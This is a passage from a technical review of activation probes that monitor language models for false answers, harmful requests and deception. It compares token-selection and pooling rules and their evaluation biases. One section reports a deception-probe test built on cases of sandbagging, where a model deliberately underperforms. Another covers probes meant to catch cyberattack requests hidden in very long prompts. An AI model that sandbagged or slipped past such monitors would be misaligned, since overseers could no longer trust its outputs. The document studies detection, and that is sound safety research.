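2. The researchers exclude replies in which the model refuses to answer.
3. They label the other replies. A reply usually counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is the right answer stored in the dataset, before any competing answer.
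4. They search the reply for the reference answer. If they find it, its tokens are the exact answer tokens.
5. If they don't find it, they ask Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to copy the short answer out of the reply. They check that the copied text really occurs in the reply and allow up to five attempts. The model can also report that the reply contains no answer.
6. They drop the question if these steps produce no valid answer.

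Some datasets have a short list of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, so simple rules locate the answer without a model.

### What the answer token adds

The AUROCs below are for two of the study's four models, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and on arithmetic word problems. For each token position, the researchers chose the layer that worked best on separate validation data.

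| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last token of the reply | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

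Across all four models and ten datasets, probes did better on the last token of the answer than on the last token of the whole reply in 38 of 40 comparisons, by 0.09 AUROC on average. In the two exceptions, both on questions about film roles, the difference was small. On trivia, switching to the answer token raised the AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama. For Mistral, the probe on the last token of the reply did worse than one at the end of the question, before the model had generated any text.

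This ranking would be less convincing if each position had been tested on different examples. Orgad and colleagues describe a single dataset for each model and task, and they keep only questions with a valid extracted answer. This implies, though they don't say so directly, that they compared all positions on the same examples. If they did, the dropped replies cannot explain why 0.85 is higher than 0.71. But both figures come from only the kept replies, and either could be different on the full set.

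### Refusals and failed extractions

Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals because they are easy to classify as incorrect. If they are easy, excluding them lowers the reported AUROC. In a related experiment, they trained probes to pick out trivia questions that a model refuses to answer in at least half of 30 attempts. These probes reached AUROCs of only 0.85 to 0.88, but predicting a tendency to refuse is harder than recognising a refusal that the model has already written.

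*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to exclude refusals, which is that a refusal is not a genuine hallucination (a false statement presented as fact). This is a choice of scope, and it doesn't inflate the reported accuracy as long as the probe is only meant to detect false statements.

Dropping failed extractions is instead meant to stop the probe from scoring well just by recognising non-answers. That makes sense in a study of what the answer tokens encode.

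Failed extraction seems to remove few examples. In a trial by Orgad and colleagues on 1,000 trivia examples, each of the four models extracted answers from its own replies and succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. Their main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the extractor for all models, and they do not report what share of examples those experiments kept.

However, dropping a small share of all examples can remove a large share of the wrong answers. Under the main procedure, the search should fail almost only on wrong answers, because a reply normally counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer, which the search then finds.

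As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 replies, of which 700 are correct and 300 are wrong. Extraction fails on 40, all of them wrong. The overall retention rate is 96%, but it is 87% among the wrong replies. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the kept replies and only guesses when it compares a dropped reply with a correct one. The AUROC on all 1,000 is then:

(260 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.80

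If the same 40 losses were spread evenly over correct and wrong replies, the AUROC would fall only to 0.82. The result also depends on how hard the dropped replies are:

| How the probe ranks the 40 dropped wrong replies | AUROC on all 1,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Above every correct reply | 0.74 |
| At random | 0.80 |
| Below every correct reply | 0.87 |

The bottom row applies if replies without an answer are as easy to recognise as refusals, but some of them are confident falsehoods. Luo and colleagues' instructions to their extraction model include a sample question about which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The sample reply is that no Swedish actress did, and Luo and colleagues label it as containing no answer. Ingrid Bergman won that Oscar, so a filter that follows these instructions would drop a false reply of the kind that a hallucination detector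 should catch.

A working monitor could flag every reply in which it finds no answer. In the illustration, this would give the AUROC of 0.87, because all 40 such replies are wrong. In practice, extraction without the reference answer would also fail on some correct replies, so the monitor would flag those too.

### A search that uses the right answer

This procedure needs the reference answer to find the answer token, which is a more basic obstacle to using it in a monitor. A monitor that had the reference answer could compare it with the reply and would not need a probe. Wang and colleagues call this "a chicken-and-egg problem".

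The search may also distort the measurement, because it locates right and wrong answers by different methods. Suppose the reference answer is "Hartford", and two replies are "The capital is Hartford, Connecticut" and "The capital is New Haven, Connecticut". In the correct reply, the probe reads "Hartford" because that is the reference answer. In the wrong reply, the extraction model might copy "New Haven, Connecticut", so the probe would read "Connecticut". If this happened often, a probe could separate right from wrong partly by recognising state names. Comparing all positions on the same replies would not reveal the problem, because the probe at the last token of the reply does not depend on the search.

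The published results suggest that any such effect is limited. Four of the ten datasets have a short list of possible answers, so simple rules should locate right and wrong answers in the same way. Moving from the last token of the reply to the last token of the answer raised the AUROC by 0.11 on average for these four datasets and by 0.08 for the six open-ended ones. The tasks differ in other ways too, but if the search caused most of the gain, the open-ended datasets should have gained more.

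Wang and colleagues' criticism also applies more to this implementation than to the idea of probing the answer. Orgad and colleagues used the reference answer to save computation, and in their 1,000-example trial the models extracted answers without it. They suggest that a small system trained to find answers might suit real applications better. But they do not report the AUROC of a probe that relies on answers located this way, which is the figure someone building a monitor would need.

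### Extraction without the reference answer

Experiments by Luo and colleagues come close to providing that figure. They instructed GPT-4o to extract the answer from each reply, whether the reply was right or wrong. For Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last answer token had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Orgad and colleagues reported 0.82 and 0.81, so Luo and colleagues' score was slightly higher on HotpotQA but lower on TriviaQA. The lower score could be a sign that the reference-based search had helped, but it could also be due to the smaller training set, of 2,000 examples instead of 10,000.

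These scores still cover only the examples that were kept. Luo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o up to five times per example, dropped the examples that still failed, and didn't report how many they dropped. They checked the extracted text by hand and found that GPT-4o had correctly identified 96.62% of the answers, 99.92% of the subjects in the questions (such as "South Carolina"), and 95.83% of the properties the questions asked about (such as "capital"). These percentages don't measure how many examples were kept. An example with a misidentified answer can stay in the data, and the probe then reads the wrong token. If the three kinds of mistake are independent, about 7.5% of examples contain at least one.

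The researchers needed the question tokens because they were studying where a probe's information comes from. They blocked attention from later tokens to the subject and property in the question, then checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. They call the examples where it changed question-anchored. In the rest, which they call answer-anchored, the probe relied mainly on the model's reply. Question-anchored examples tended to involve better-known subjects, and the model answered them correctly more often.

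Luo and colleagues checked whether this division depended on exact answer tokens by repeating the experiments with probes at the final token of the reply and at the token just before the answer. The results followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the choice of token does not create the two groups. It does not test the effect of dropping examples, because even the version that reads the final token has to locate the subject and property in the question, and the researchers kept only examples where extraction succeeded. If extraction fails more often for obscure subjects, this filter removes mostly answer-anchored examples and makes that group look smaller than it is.

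The study's best detector depends even more on finding the right tokens, because it adjusts attention from the answer tokens to the question tokens. To use it on new text, a monitor would have to locate both sets. The detector raises the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.83.

### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. They observe that models often state the answer in the first sentence, so they read the last token of that sentence. A short program finds the first full stop that ends a sentence, skipping those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." and "U.S." A reply without a full stop can be read at its last token, so no replies have to be dropped.

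They tested the rule on five question-answering datasets, with small neural networks as probes. These are the AUROCs at the last token of the whole reply and at the last token of the first sentence:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whole reply | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first sentence | Mistral-7B-Instruct, whole reply | Mistral-7B-Instruct, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
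| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The gain is much larger for Llama because it tends to keep writing until it reaches the limit of 30 tokens, repeating itself, drifting off the question or contradicting its first answer. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the end of the first sentence is often also the end of the reply. Mistral seems to represent correctness much better than Llama at the last token of the whole reply, but the difference disappears at the end of the first sentence.

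Reply length may also help explain why Mistral's last-token score on TriviaQA is much higher in Wang and colleagues' study (0.85) than in Orgad and colleagues' (0.71). Wang and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible, which keeps the last token close to the answer. They also used a newer version of Mistral and a more powerful type of probe, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

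Wang and colleagues did not compare their rule with a probe at the exact answer token, so it is unclear how much accuracy the simpler method loses. The test conditions also favoured the rule, because a model that has to be brief usually answers straight away. In the reply "Connecticut lies in New England, between New York and Rhode Island. Its capital city is Hartford", the rule would select the full stop after "Rhode Island", before the model has named the capital. It would fail in the same way on most replies in which the model reasons first and answers at the end.

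A reply can also change its answer. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No." and then concluded that both were American and the answer was yes. The first-sentence rule selects the "No". If the label describes the whole reply, a probe that correctly classifies "No" as false will be marked wrong. If the researchers relabel the first sentence instead, they no longer evaluate the probe on the reply's final answer.

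### A fixed answer format

Researchers can avoid the search by telling the model where to put its answer. For mathematics problems, Lu asked for short reasoning followed by a line with only the final number. For questions about films, Lu asked for only the actor's name. Once any closing full stop is removed, the last token of the reply is the last token of the answer, so researchers need the reference answer only for the label.

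The cost is that replies in the wrong format become unusable. Lu discarded mathematical replies that gave several candidate answers, or an expression instead of a number. The study needed one correct and one wrong usable reply among eight per question, and kept the pair only if the model judged both with confidence. The table shows how many pairs remained after each step, from the pools of 5,549 mathematics questions and 17,856 film questions:

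| Model | Mathematics: usable pairs | Mathematics: confident verdicts on both | Films: usable pairs | Films: confident verdicts on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,703 | 2,307 | 1,101 | 912 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,394 | 1,539 | 3,682 | 2,780 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,605 | 2,370 | 1,766 | 1,660 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,584 | 362 | 1,093 | 508 |

The final retention rate ranges from 3% for OLMo on films to 43% for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics. Before this filtering, Lu had reduced the mathematics pool from 16,700 questions by removing those that a smaller model always solved or answered at length.

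These counts do not show how many questions were lost to formatting, because a question also fails the first requirement if all eight replies are right or all eight are wrong. That probably explains most of the losses on films, where a model that hasn't learned the answer will rarely produce the actor's name by chance. The confidence requirement removed 77% of OLMo's usable pairs in mathematics but only 6% of Qwen2.5-14B's on films.

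Keeping pairs does prevent the class imbalance that affects the procedure of Orgad and colleagues. Every kept question supplies one correct and one wrong reply, so the classes stay balanced even if wrong replies break the format more often.

Lu needed this selection to test whether correctness probes detect correctness or the model's own assessment of its answer. The two usually agree, so the test used only wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. Lu trained a simple linear probe to separate right from wrong answers on one task, then applied it to these conflicting cases from the other task. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.57 to 0.87.

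A probe applied to the right token can therefore score well on ordinary replies and still fail on errors that the model treats as true. Requiring confident verdicts excludes borderline cases and so might exaggerate this result, but Lu found the same main pattern with other confidence thresholds.

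## Probes that read every token

If a probe reads every token in a text and pools the results into one score, researchers don't need to know where the answer is. They can score every text instead of dropping those whose event begins in the wrong place. But they have to choose a pooling rule, and that choice can change the result as much as the choice of token position.

### Six rules applied to one reply

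Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Connecticut, and it replies "It is Boston, of course". If each word and the comma count as one token, the reply has six tokens, and the wrong answer is token 3. A linear probe for wrong answers scores the tokens −2, −1, 4, 1, −1 and −2. For the correct reply "It is Hartford, of course", the scores are −2, −1, −3, −1, −1 and −2.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines and compares six ways of combining per-token scores into a single score. In the formulas, s_t is the score of token t, h_t is its activation, and T is the number of tokens.

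| Rule | Score for the whole text | "Boston" | "Hartford" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | −0.17 | −1.67 |
| Maximum | max(s_1, …, s_T) | 4 | −1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average of k neighbouring scores | 2.5 | −1 |
| Softmax | Σ a_t·s_t, where a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/φ) | 0.90 | −1.56 |
| Attention | Σ a_t·(v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j) | 3.00 | −2.68 |

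The last token has the same score in both replies, although the probe detected the mistake at token 3. A probe trained on last tokens might do better, since attention carries information forward. The replies' mean scores differ by 1.5 and their maximum scores by 5.

The maximum of rolling means, here with k = 2, is less sensitive to a single stray token than the plain maximum. Softmax pooling is an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ sets how much more. A very small φ gives nearly the maximum, and a very large φ gives nearly the mean. With φ = 5, "Boston" gets 35% of the weight, compared with 17% in a plain average.

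An attention probe learns two lists of weights, q and v. The query q determines how much attention each token gets, and v determines the token's score. The example assumes that q·h is 3 at the city and 0 elsewhere, which gives the city 80% of the attention, and that v·h equals the scores listed above. Because q and v are separate, a token can have a high score but get little attention. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" scored as dangerous, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as harmless.

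### When only the whole text has a label

A label such as "wrong" usually applies to a whole reply, and nobody has marked the token that makes it wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. Each text is a bag of tokens with a single label, and the probe has to learn which tokens matter. Researchers usually assume that a positive bag contains at least one positive token and a negative bag contains none.

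*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) applies this idea in a detector called HaMI, which scores every token in a reply and selects the k highest. These should be the false tokens if the reply is false, and are the tokens that look most like a false claim if it is correct. Training raises the scores in false replies and lowers them in correct ones.

At the start of training, the selected tokens are almost arbitrary. "It" and "is" have the same activations in the Boston and Hartford replies, so the upward and downward corrections at those tokens cancel out. The corrections at "Boston" and "Hartford" don't cancel, so the probe gradually learns to pick out the wrong city.

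A mean spreads each training correction over all the tokens, including those that carry no information. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, calculate how much this weakens training. Their detector computes 256 learned features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature across the reply, and scores the resulting list. If each feature is active on a tenth of the tokens, and the token with the highest value also has the largest activation among the active ones, the correction is at least ten times as large with the maximum as with the mean. This result compares single corrections at the same weights and does not prove that the maximum is more accurate after training.

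With max pooling, the result also depends on whether the probe scores the tokens before or after pooling. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The token scores are 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. If we instead take the maximum of each coordinate first, we get (3, 3), which matches neither token's activation and has a score of 0. Mean pooling gives 0 in either order.

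Fujikawa and Sato found the same sensitivity to order in practice. When they computed the features before pooling, max pooling did better than mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they pooled the raw activations first, max pooling did worse in nine of the twelve. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, computing the features first raised the AUROC of max pooling from 0.88 to 0.94.

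### Labelling individual tokens

The alternative is to label individual tokens. A small forum experiment, *Try training token-level probes*, compared this with three simpler ways of training probes on a model with half a billion parameters. The texts were incorrect answers, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London", each paired with a correct counterpart.

A probe trained on the mean activation did about as well as one trained on the last token. A probe trained on every token with the label of its whole answer did badly, as expected, because the words before "London" are the same in the true and false versions. For the remaining probe, a second language model marked the false tokens. This probe usually responded only at the false words, and it also classified whole statements better than the mean probe.

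That result is encouraging, but the token-level probe had only 114 labelled statements, and the two probes had different test sets. The token-level probe did not generalize well to a few statements in another format. It also had trouble with words of several tokens, which the labelling model had marked inconsistently.

Labelling also led the experiment to drop examples again. It excluded the answers in which the labelling model skipped tokens, about 10% of the roughly 150, and those in which the model marked no false token, about 30%. *CORTEX* (2026), which trains a detector on token-level labels for false claims, addresses a related problem. Human annotators tend to mark whole passages, so its method smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens to favour continuous stretches with the same label.

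### Evidence in one place or everywhere

The best pooling rule depends partly on how much of the text contains evidence. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training texts were synthetic, and the six test datasets came from other sources. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and performed similarly, while using only the last token consistently gave poor results. The attention and softmax probes reached average AUROCs above 0.91.

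Their explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and those three rules give every token some weight. The two rules based on a maximum nearly matched them on one set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough to identify the serious cases. The mean performed best with few training examples, but the attention and softmax probes overtook it with more.

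False answers to short questions are a more natural fit for the maximum, because the error may be a single name. Fujikawa and Sato tested this on four question-answering datasets with average reply lengths of 6 to 35 tokens, and on long answers of about 740 tokens. The short-answer AUROCs below are averages over the four datasets:

| Model and replies | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
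| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, short | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, long | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Pooling helps much more on the long answers, where the last token can be hundreds of tokens away from an error. On the short answers, the last token even beats the mean for the largest model. The mean and maximum can be compared directly because both use the same features and tuning. The last-token figures come from a different kind of probe, so part of the gap between them and the pooled figures may not be due to pooling.

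On the long answers, the maximum beats the mean by less than one might expect, given that it can detect a single error. The labels may explain this. Fujikawa and Sato counted a long answer as false only if at least 10% of its checked names and other entities were unsupported, so a typical false answer contains several errors.

### How bad is the last token?

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, report an even larger gap between pooled and last-token probes. Their probes predict from a model's prompt and reasoning whether its final reply will be harmful. They tested seven reasoning models with four kinds of training data, and the last token did worse than both pooling rules in all 28 combinations. These are the AUROCs averaged over the models:

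| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts placed in a template that asks about harm | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The same kind of template, replies only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Texts without a template | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Each model's own prompts and reasoning | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The gap between the last token and the maximum is as wide as 0.35 when the training texts are template replies, but only 0.10 when they are the model's own prompts and reasoning. Much of the last token's weakness here is therefore probably due to a mismatch between training and test positions. A last-token probe reads only the end of a text, and the end of a template is unlike the end of a long chain of reasoning.

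The remaining gap fits another observation in the study. When the researchers read the unpooled probe at each token in turn, its output, which lies between 0 and 1, moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A single reading therefore depends heavily on where the reasoning happens to stop. For a steadier signal, they took the highest value of each feature so far:

z_t = max(z_1, …, z_t)

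Each z on the right is a list of features for one token, and z_t on the left is the pooled list that the probe scores. The pooling uses no later tokens, so a monitor can update the score while the model is still writing. Fujikawa and Sato found that keeping such a running maximum added a median of 0.5% to the response time.

Even with max pooling, the probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues had trouble predicting errors on two sets of mathematics problems, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.76. For one model, the labels contributed to the poor results, because the scoring program required an exact match and the model often formatted its answer incorrectly. A study that read a fixed token position might have dropped those replies. A pooled probe can score them, but they still need correct labels.

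Last-token probes did better in some other tests. EleutherAI, a research group, compared attention, mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models. The mean usually did best on eleven datasets that included news topics, banking queries and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The last token usually did best on datasets from an earlier study, *Neurons in a Haystack*. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found no single best method. The last token did best at detecting environmental content, and the maximum did best at detecting social and corporate-governance content.

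EleutherAI's attention probe should in principle cover both cases, because it adds a learned position term to the query:

a_t = exp(q·h_t + p·t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j + p·j)

If q and p are zero, all tokens have equal weight and the result is a mean. If p is very large, almost all the weight goes to the last token. The probe can also have several heads, each with its own q, v and p, and add up their outputs.

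The attention probe beat the mean probe on most of the eleven datasets with eight heads, but its results with one head were mixed. On the *Neurons in a Haystack* datasets, the results were noisy, and even eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. So training does not always find the best position, even when the formula allows it. The mean probe also improved when EleutherAI used a different optimization algorithm, which narrowed the attention probe's lead.

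### Very long prompts

A short event barely changes the mean score of a very long text. If the Boston and Hartford replies each had 54 more tokens with a score of −1 at the end, the difference between their means would fall from 1.5 to 0.15, while the difference between their maximums would still be 5.

Attention weights have a similar problem because they must add up to 1. Suppose q·h is 8 higher at one important token than at all the others. That token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in one of 900,000.

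Kramár and colleagues met this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts. They then hid attack requests in prompts full of computer code and close to the length limit of about a million tokens, and measured how many attacks each probe missed:

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
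|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of attention averages over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum for each head, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum for each head, trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

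The mean and attention probes do fairly well on short attacks but are almost useless on long ones. The attention probe can handle long prompts if its training includes them, but training on them took 22 times the resources. The rule that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. An important token is then averaged with only nine others, however long the prompt is.

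The probes that use a plain maximum miss almost no long attacks, but two of them raise false alarms on a large share of harmless prompts. Each additional token is another chance for a score to exceed the threshold, and Kramár and colleagues had set the thresholds on data without long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A text of 100 tokens would raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and a text of 10,000 tokens would do so 63% of the time. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real false-alarm rates rise more slowly with length.

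### When length passes for signal

The same effect can inflate an AUROC, even for a probe that has learned nothing and gives every token a random score. If each wrong reply has 20 tokens and each correct one has 10, the highest of the 30 scores in a pair falls in the wrong reply two times out of three, so with max pooling the probe would have an AUROC of 0.67. If the lengths were swapped, its AUROC would be 0.33.

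A simple check is to measure how well length alone predicts the label. Fujikawa and Sato did this for their long answers and found an AUROC of at most 0.59, well below the 0.74 to 0.78 of max pooling. A correlation with length can also lower a probe's AUROC. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), correcting for this raised one probe's AUROC from 0.466 to 0.510, which is still barely better than guessing.

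Reply length can distort a pooled probe's estimate of how much an alignment filter inflated a score. If the filter kept only replies that begin with the answer, the dropped replies will usually be longer. Taking the mean over tokens then dilutes the answer more in the dropped replies, and taking the maximum is more likely to pick up a stray high score. A pooled probe could therefore do worse on the dropped replies even if their answers were just as easy to classify. Comparing kept and dropped replies of similar length would remove much of this difference, but none of the pooling studies in this section does this.

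### Training and scoring with different rules

Probes can also do badly when researchers fit them at one position and then apply them to every token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, calculated probe weights from the last tokens of short texts and used the same weights in two ways. In one test they scored only the last token, and in the other they scored every token of the answer or review and kept the maximum. The AUROCs for three models were:

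| Task | Model | Last token | Maximum, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false answers | Llama | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| True or false answers | Qwen | 0.957 | 0.865 |
| True or false answers | Gemma | 0.969 | 0.868 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Llama | 0.983 | 0.940 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Qwen | 0.968 | 0.890 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Gemma | 0.982 | 0.928 |

The maximum scored 0.043 to 0.101 lower in every row. But Sadeghi and Becker did not fit weights on all token positions, and they note that such weights might do better. When they recalculated the weights from averaged activations for mean pooling, the mean came within 0.016 of the last token in all six cases. Its small gains on the reviews were not statistically significant.

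The last token does so well here partly because each true or false example is a question followed by one reference answer, so the final token comes at the end of the answer. When texts line up this way, a probe that reads a fixed position loses little accuracy.

### Choices that pooling leaves open

Researchers still have to decide which tokens go into the pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies them with a "detection mask", and even its last-token rule uses the last token inside the mask. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of pooling rules, includes averages over content words only, over names only, and over the final token of each word. The last rule takes one token from "Hamburg" and one from "Hambourg", however many tokens each has. But averaging only over names is impossible in a text without any, so researchers again have to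 drop some texts or add a second rule.

The choice of tokens can even reverse the effect of a change in the data. A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained probes for deception on role-playing dialogues and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive answers were cases of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In a second version of the test, a fixed sentence containing only the selected answer replaced each reply:

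| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Each row has its own probe, trained and tested with the same pooling rule, so a mismatch between training and testing rules can't explain the results. The fixed format appears to help when activations are averaged over whole replies and to hurt when they are averaged over the last four tokens. Neither probe was a useful detector, since three of the four AUROCs are below 0.5. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning behind the deception labels, so the probes may have had little deception left to detect.

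Probes that pool across tokens still need a rule for labelling replies without a recognisable answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* counts a multiple-choice reply as wrong if the scoring program cannot match it to any of the options. For some models, such replies were systematically longer, with a correlation of 0.475 in one case. Keeping them avoids dropping examples, but a probe could then use length to help predict the label.

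Studies may also drop texts for reasons unrelated to aligning tokens. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. They removed conversations with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed borderline cases. Their AUROCs above 0.91 therefore describe how well the probes separate clearly high-stakes conversations from clearly low-stakes ones. The figure for all conversations would probably be lower.

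## Methods that locate the event in each example

Researchers who want to probe the event itself, instead of pooling over the whole text, have to find it in each text separately. They can extract the answer from a free-form reply, label stretches of text by role, rank tokens by how strongly they relate to a topic, or look for the point where a text turns from true to false. These methods can handle events that start at different tokens, but a score may still cover only part of the data, even when no text has been dropped.

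### Labelling stretches of text by role

Full and partial alignment assign roles to single tokens. Haklay and colleagues instead use a schema, an ordered list of roles that can each cover several tokens. If "Black Plague" replaces "war" in their example sentence, "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", each is a single span called "subject", so the two sentences line up despite their different lengths.

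The purpose is to find circuits, not to train probes. For every connection between two components of a model, at particular token positions, the method estimates how much the model's answer would change if that connection carried a value from another prompt. To combine these estimates across sentences, Haklay and colleagues add them up within spans and then average over the examples:

g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

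Here e is a connection between two spans, and D is the set of examples. For each example x, the inner sum covers all the connections e′ between tokens in those two spans. If the connection from the subject to the last word has a score of 0.6 for "war" in one sentence, and scores of 0.1 for "Black" and 0.4 for "Plague" in the other, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, and the average is 0.55. Averaging by token index would instead combine "Plague" with "lasted".

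Opposite effects can still cancel within a span, as they can when a method sums scores over all positions. A schema therefore works best when each span contains only tokens that the model uses in a similar way.

### Automatic schemas and the examples they lose

Writing a schema by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues automated it:

1. A language model sees three groups of five examples and proposes a schema for each group.
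2. It merges the three proposals into one.
3. It tries to apply the merged schema to all 15 examples, and starts again if it fails on 20% or more.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies the final schema to every example in the dataset.

A program checks that the spans are in the right order and that every token belongs to exactly one span. In one version, the language model also receives a mask marking the tokens that most influence the studied model's answer, so that it can give them their own spans.

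The mask changed the schema for the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence with a later year. Without the mask, the schema put all four digits of the start year in one span, but with it, the schema separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema did. This separation matters because only the last two digits determine which continuations are correct.

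To evaluate a circuit, the researchers switched off everything outside it and counted how often its top prediction matched the whole model's. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored them. In the greater-than task, the circuits that distinguished positions needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. The schemas made with the mask did about as well as those made by humans.

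Examples that fail the program's check are dropped, so schemas bring back a small alignment filter. Haklay and colleagues accepted a run only if at least 90% of examples passed, and compared all circuits on the examples that passed in every run. They also filtered by the model's answer. For indirect objects they kept prompts that the model completed correctly. For a task about pronouns and professions they kept those on which it gave the wrong, gender-stereotyped answer. The table shows how many examples met each requirement, using the schemas made with the mask:

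| Task and model | Gave the required answer | Passed the schema check, best of three runs | Passed, worst of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 92.5% | 98.7% | 65.2% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3-8B | 71.7% | 96.1% | 88.1% |
| Pronouns, Llama-3-8B | 64.8% | 96.5% | 71.4% |

In the best runs, the answer filter removed far more examples than the schema did. But in its worst run, the same labelling procedure lost about a third of the GPT-2 examples, so a study that uses automatic labels should report how many examples passed.

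Labels that pass the check can still be wrong. When a person applied the same schemas, their labels matched the automatic ones on 82% to 100% of spans, depending on the task and method. Haklay and colleagues kept the mislabelled examples because they had no automatic way to find them.

A schema also requires the roles to come in the same order in every prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object comes before the subject. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the subject comes first. Haklay and colleagues split these prompts into two datasets, each with its own schema. One schema could cover both if the two names shared a single span, but that span would mix the right answer with the wrong one.

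A probing study could use the same labels by averaging the activations in a span or reading its last token. These experiments show that schemas can work with surrounding text of varying length, but not how well averaging or reading the last token would work for long names, because the names and professions in the data were still single tokens.

### Ranking tokens by a signal

Some information has no obvious place in a text. In the grid experiment by Dimofte and colleagues, for instance, a model may represent its next move at many points in its reasoning. To find these points, they use a label-free measure called J-Lens loudness.

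A lens translates an activation from the middle of a model into probabilities for words. The simplest kind applies the model's final prediction step directly to the activation, although middle layers may represent information differently from the last one. The J-Lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that describes how, on average, a small change at this layer changes the activation at the last layer. (J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a matrix.) Loudness is the logarithm of the total probability the lens then gives to a chosen list of words:

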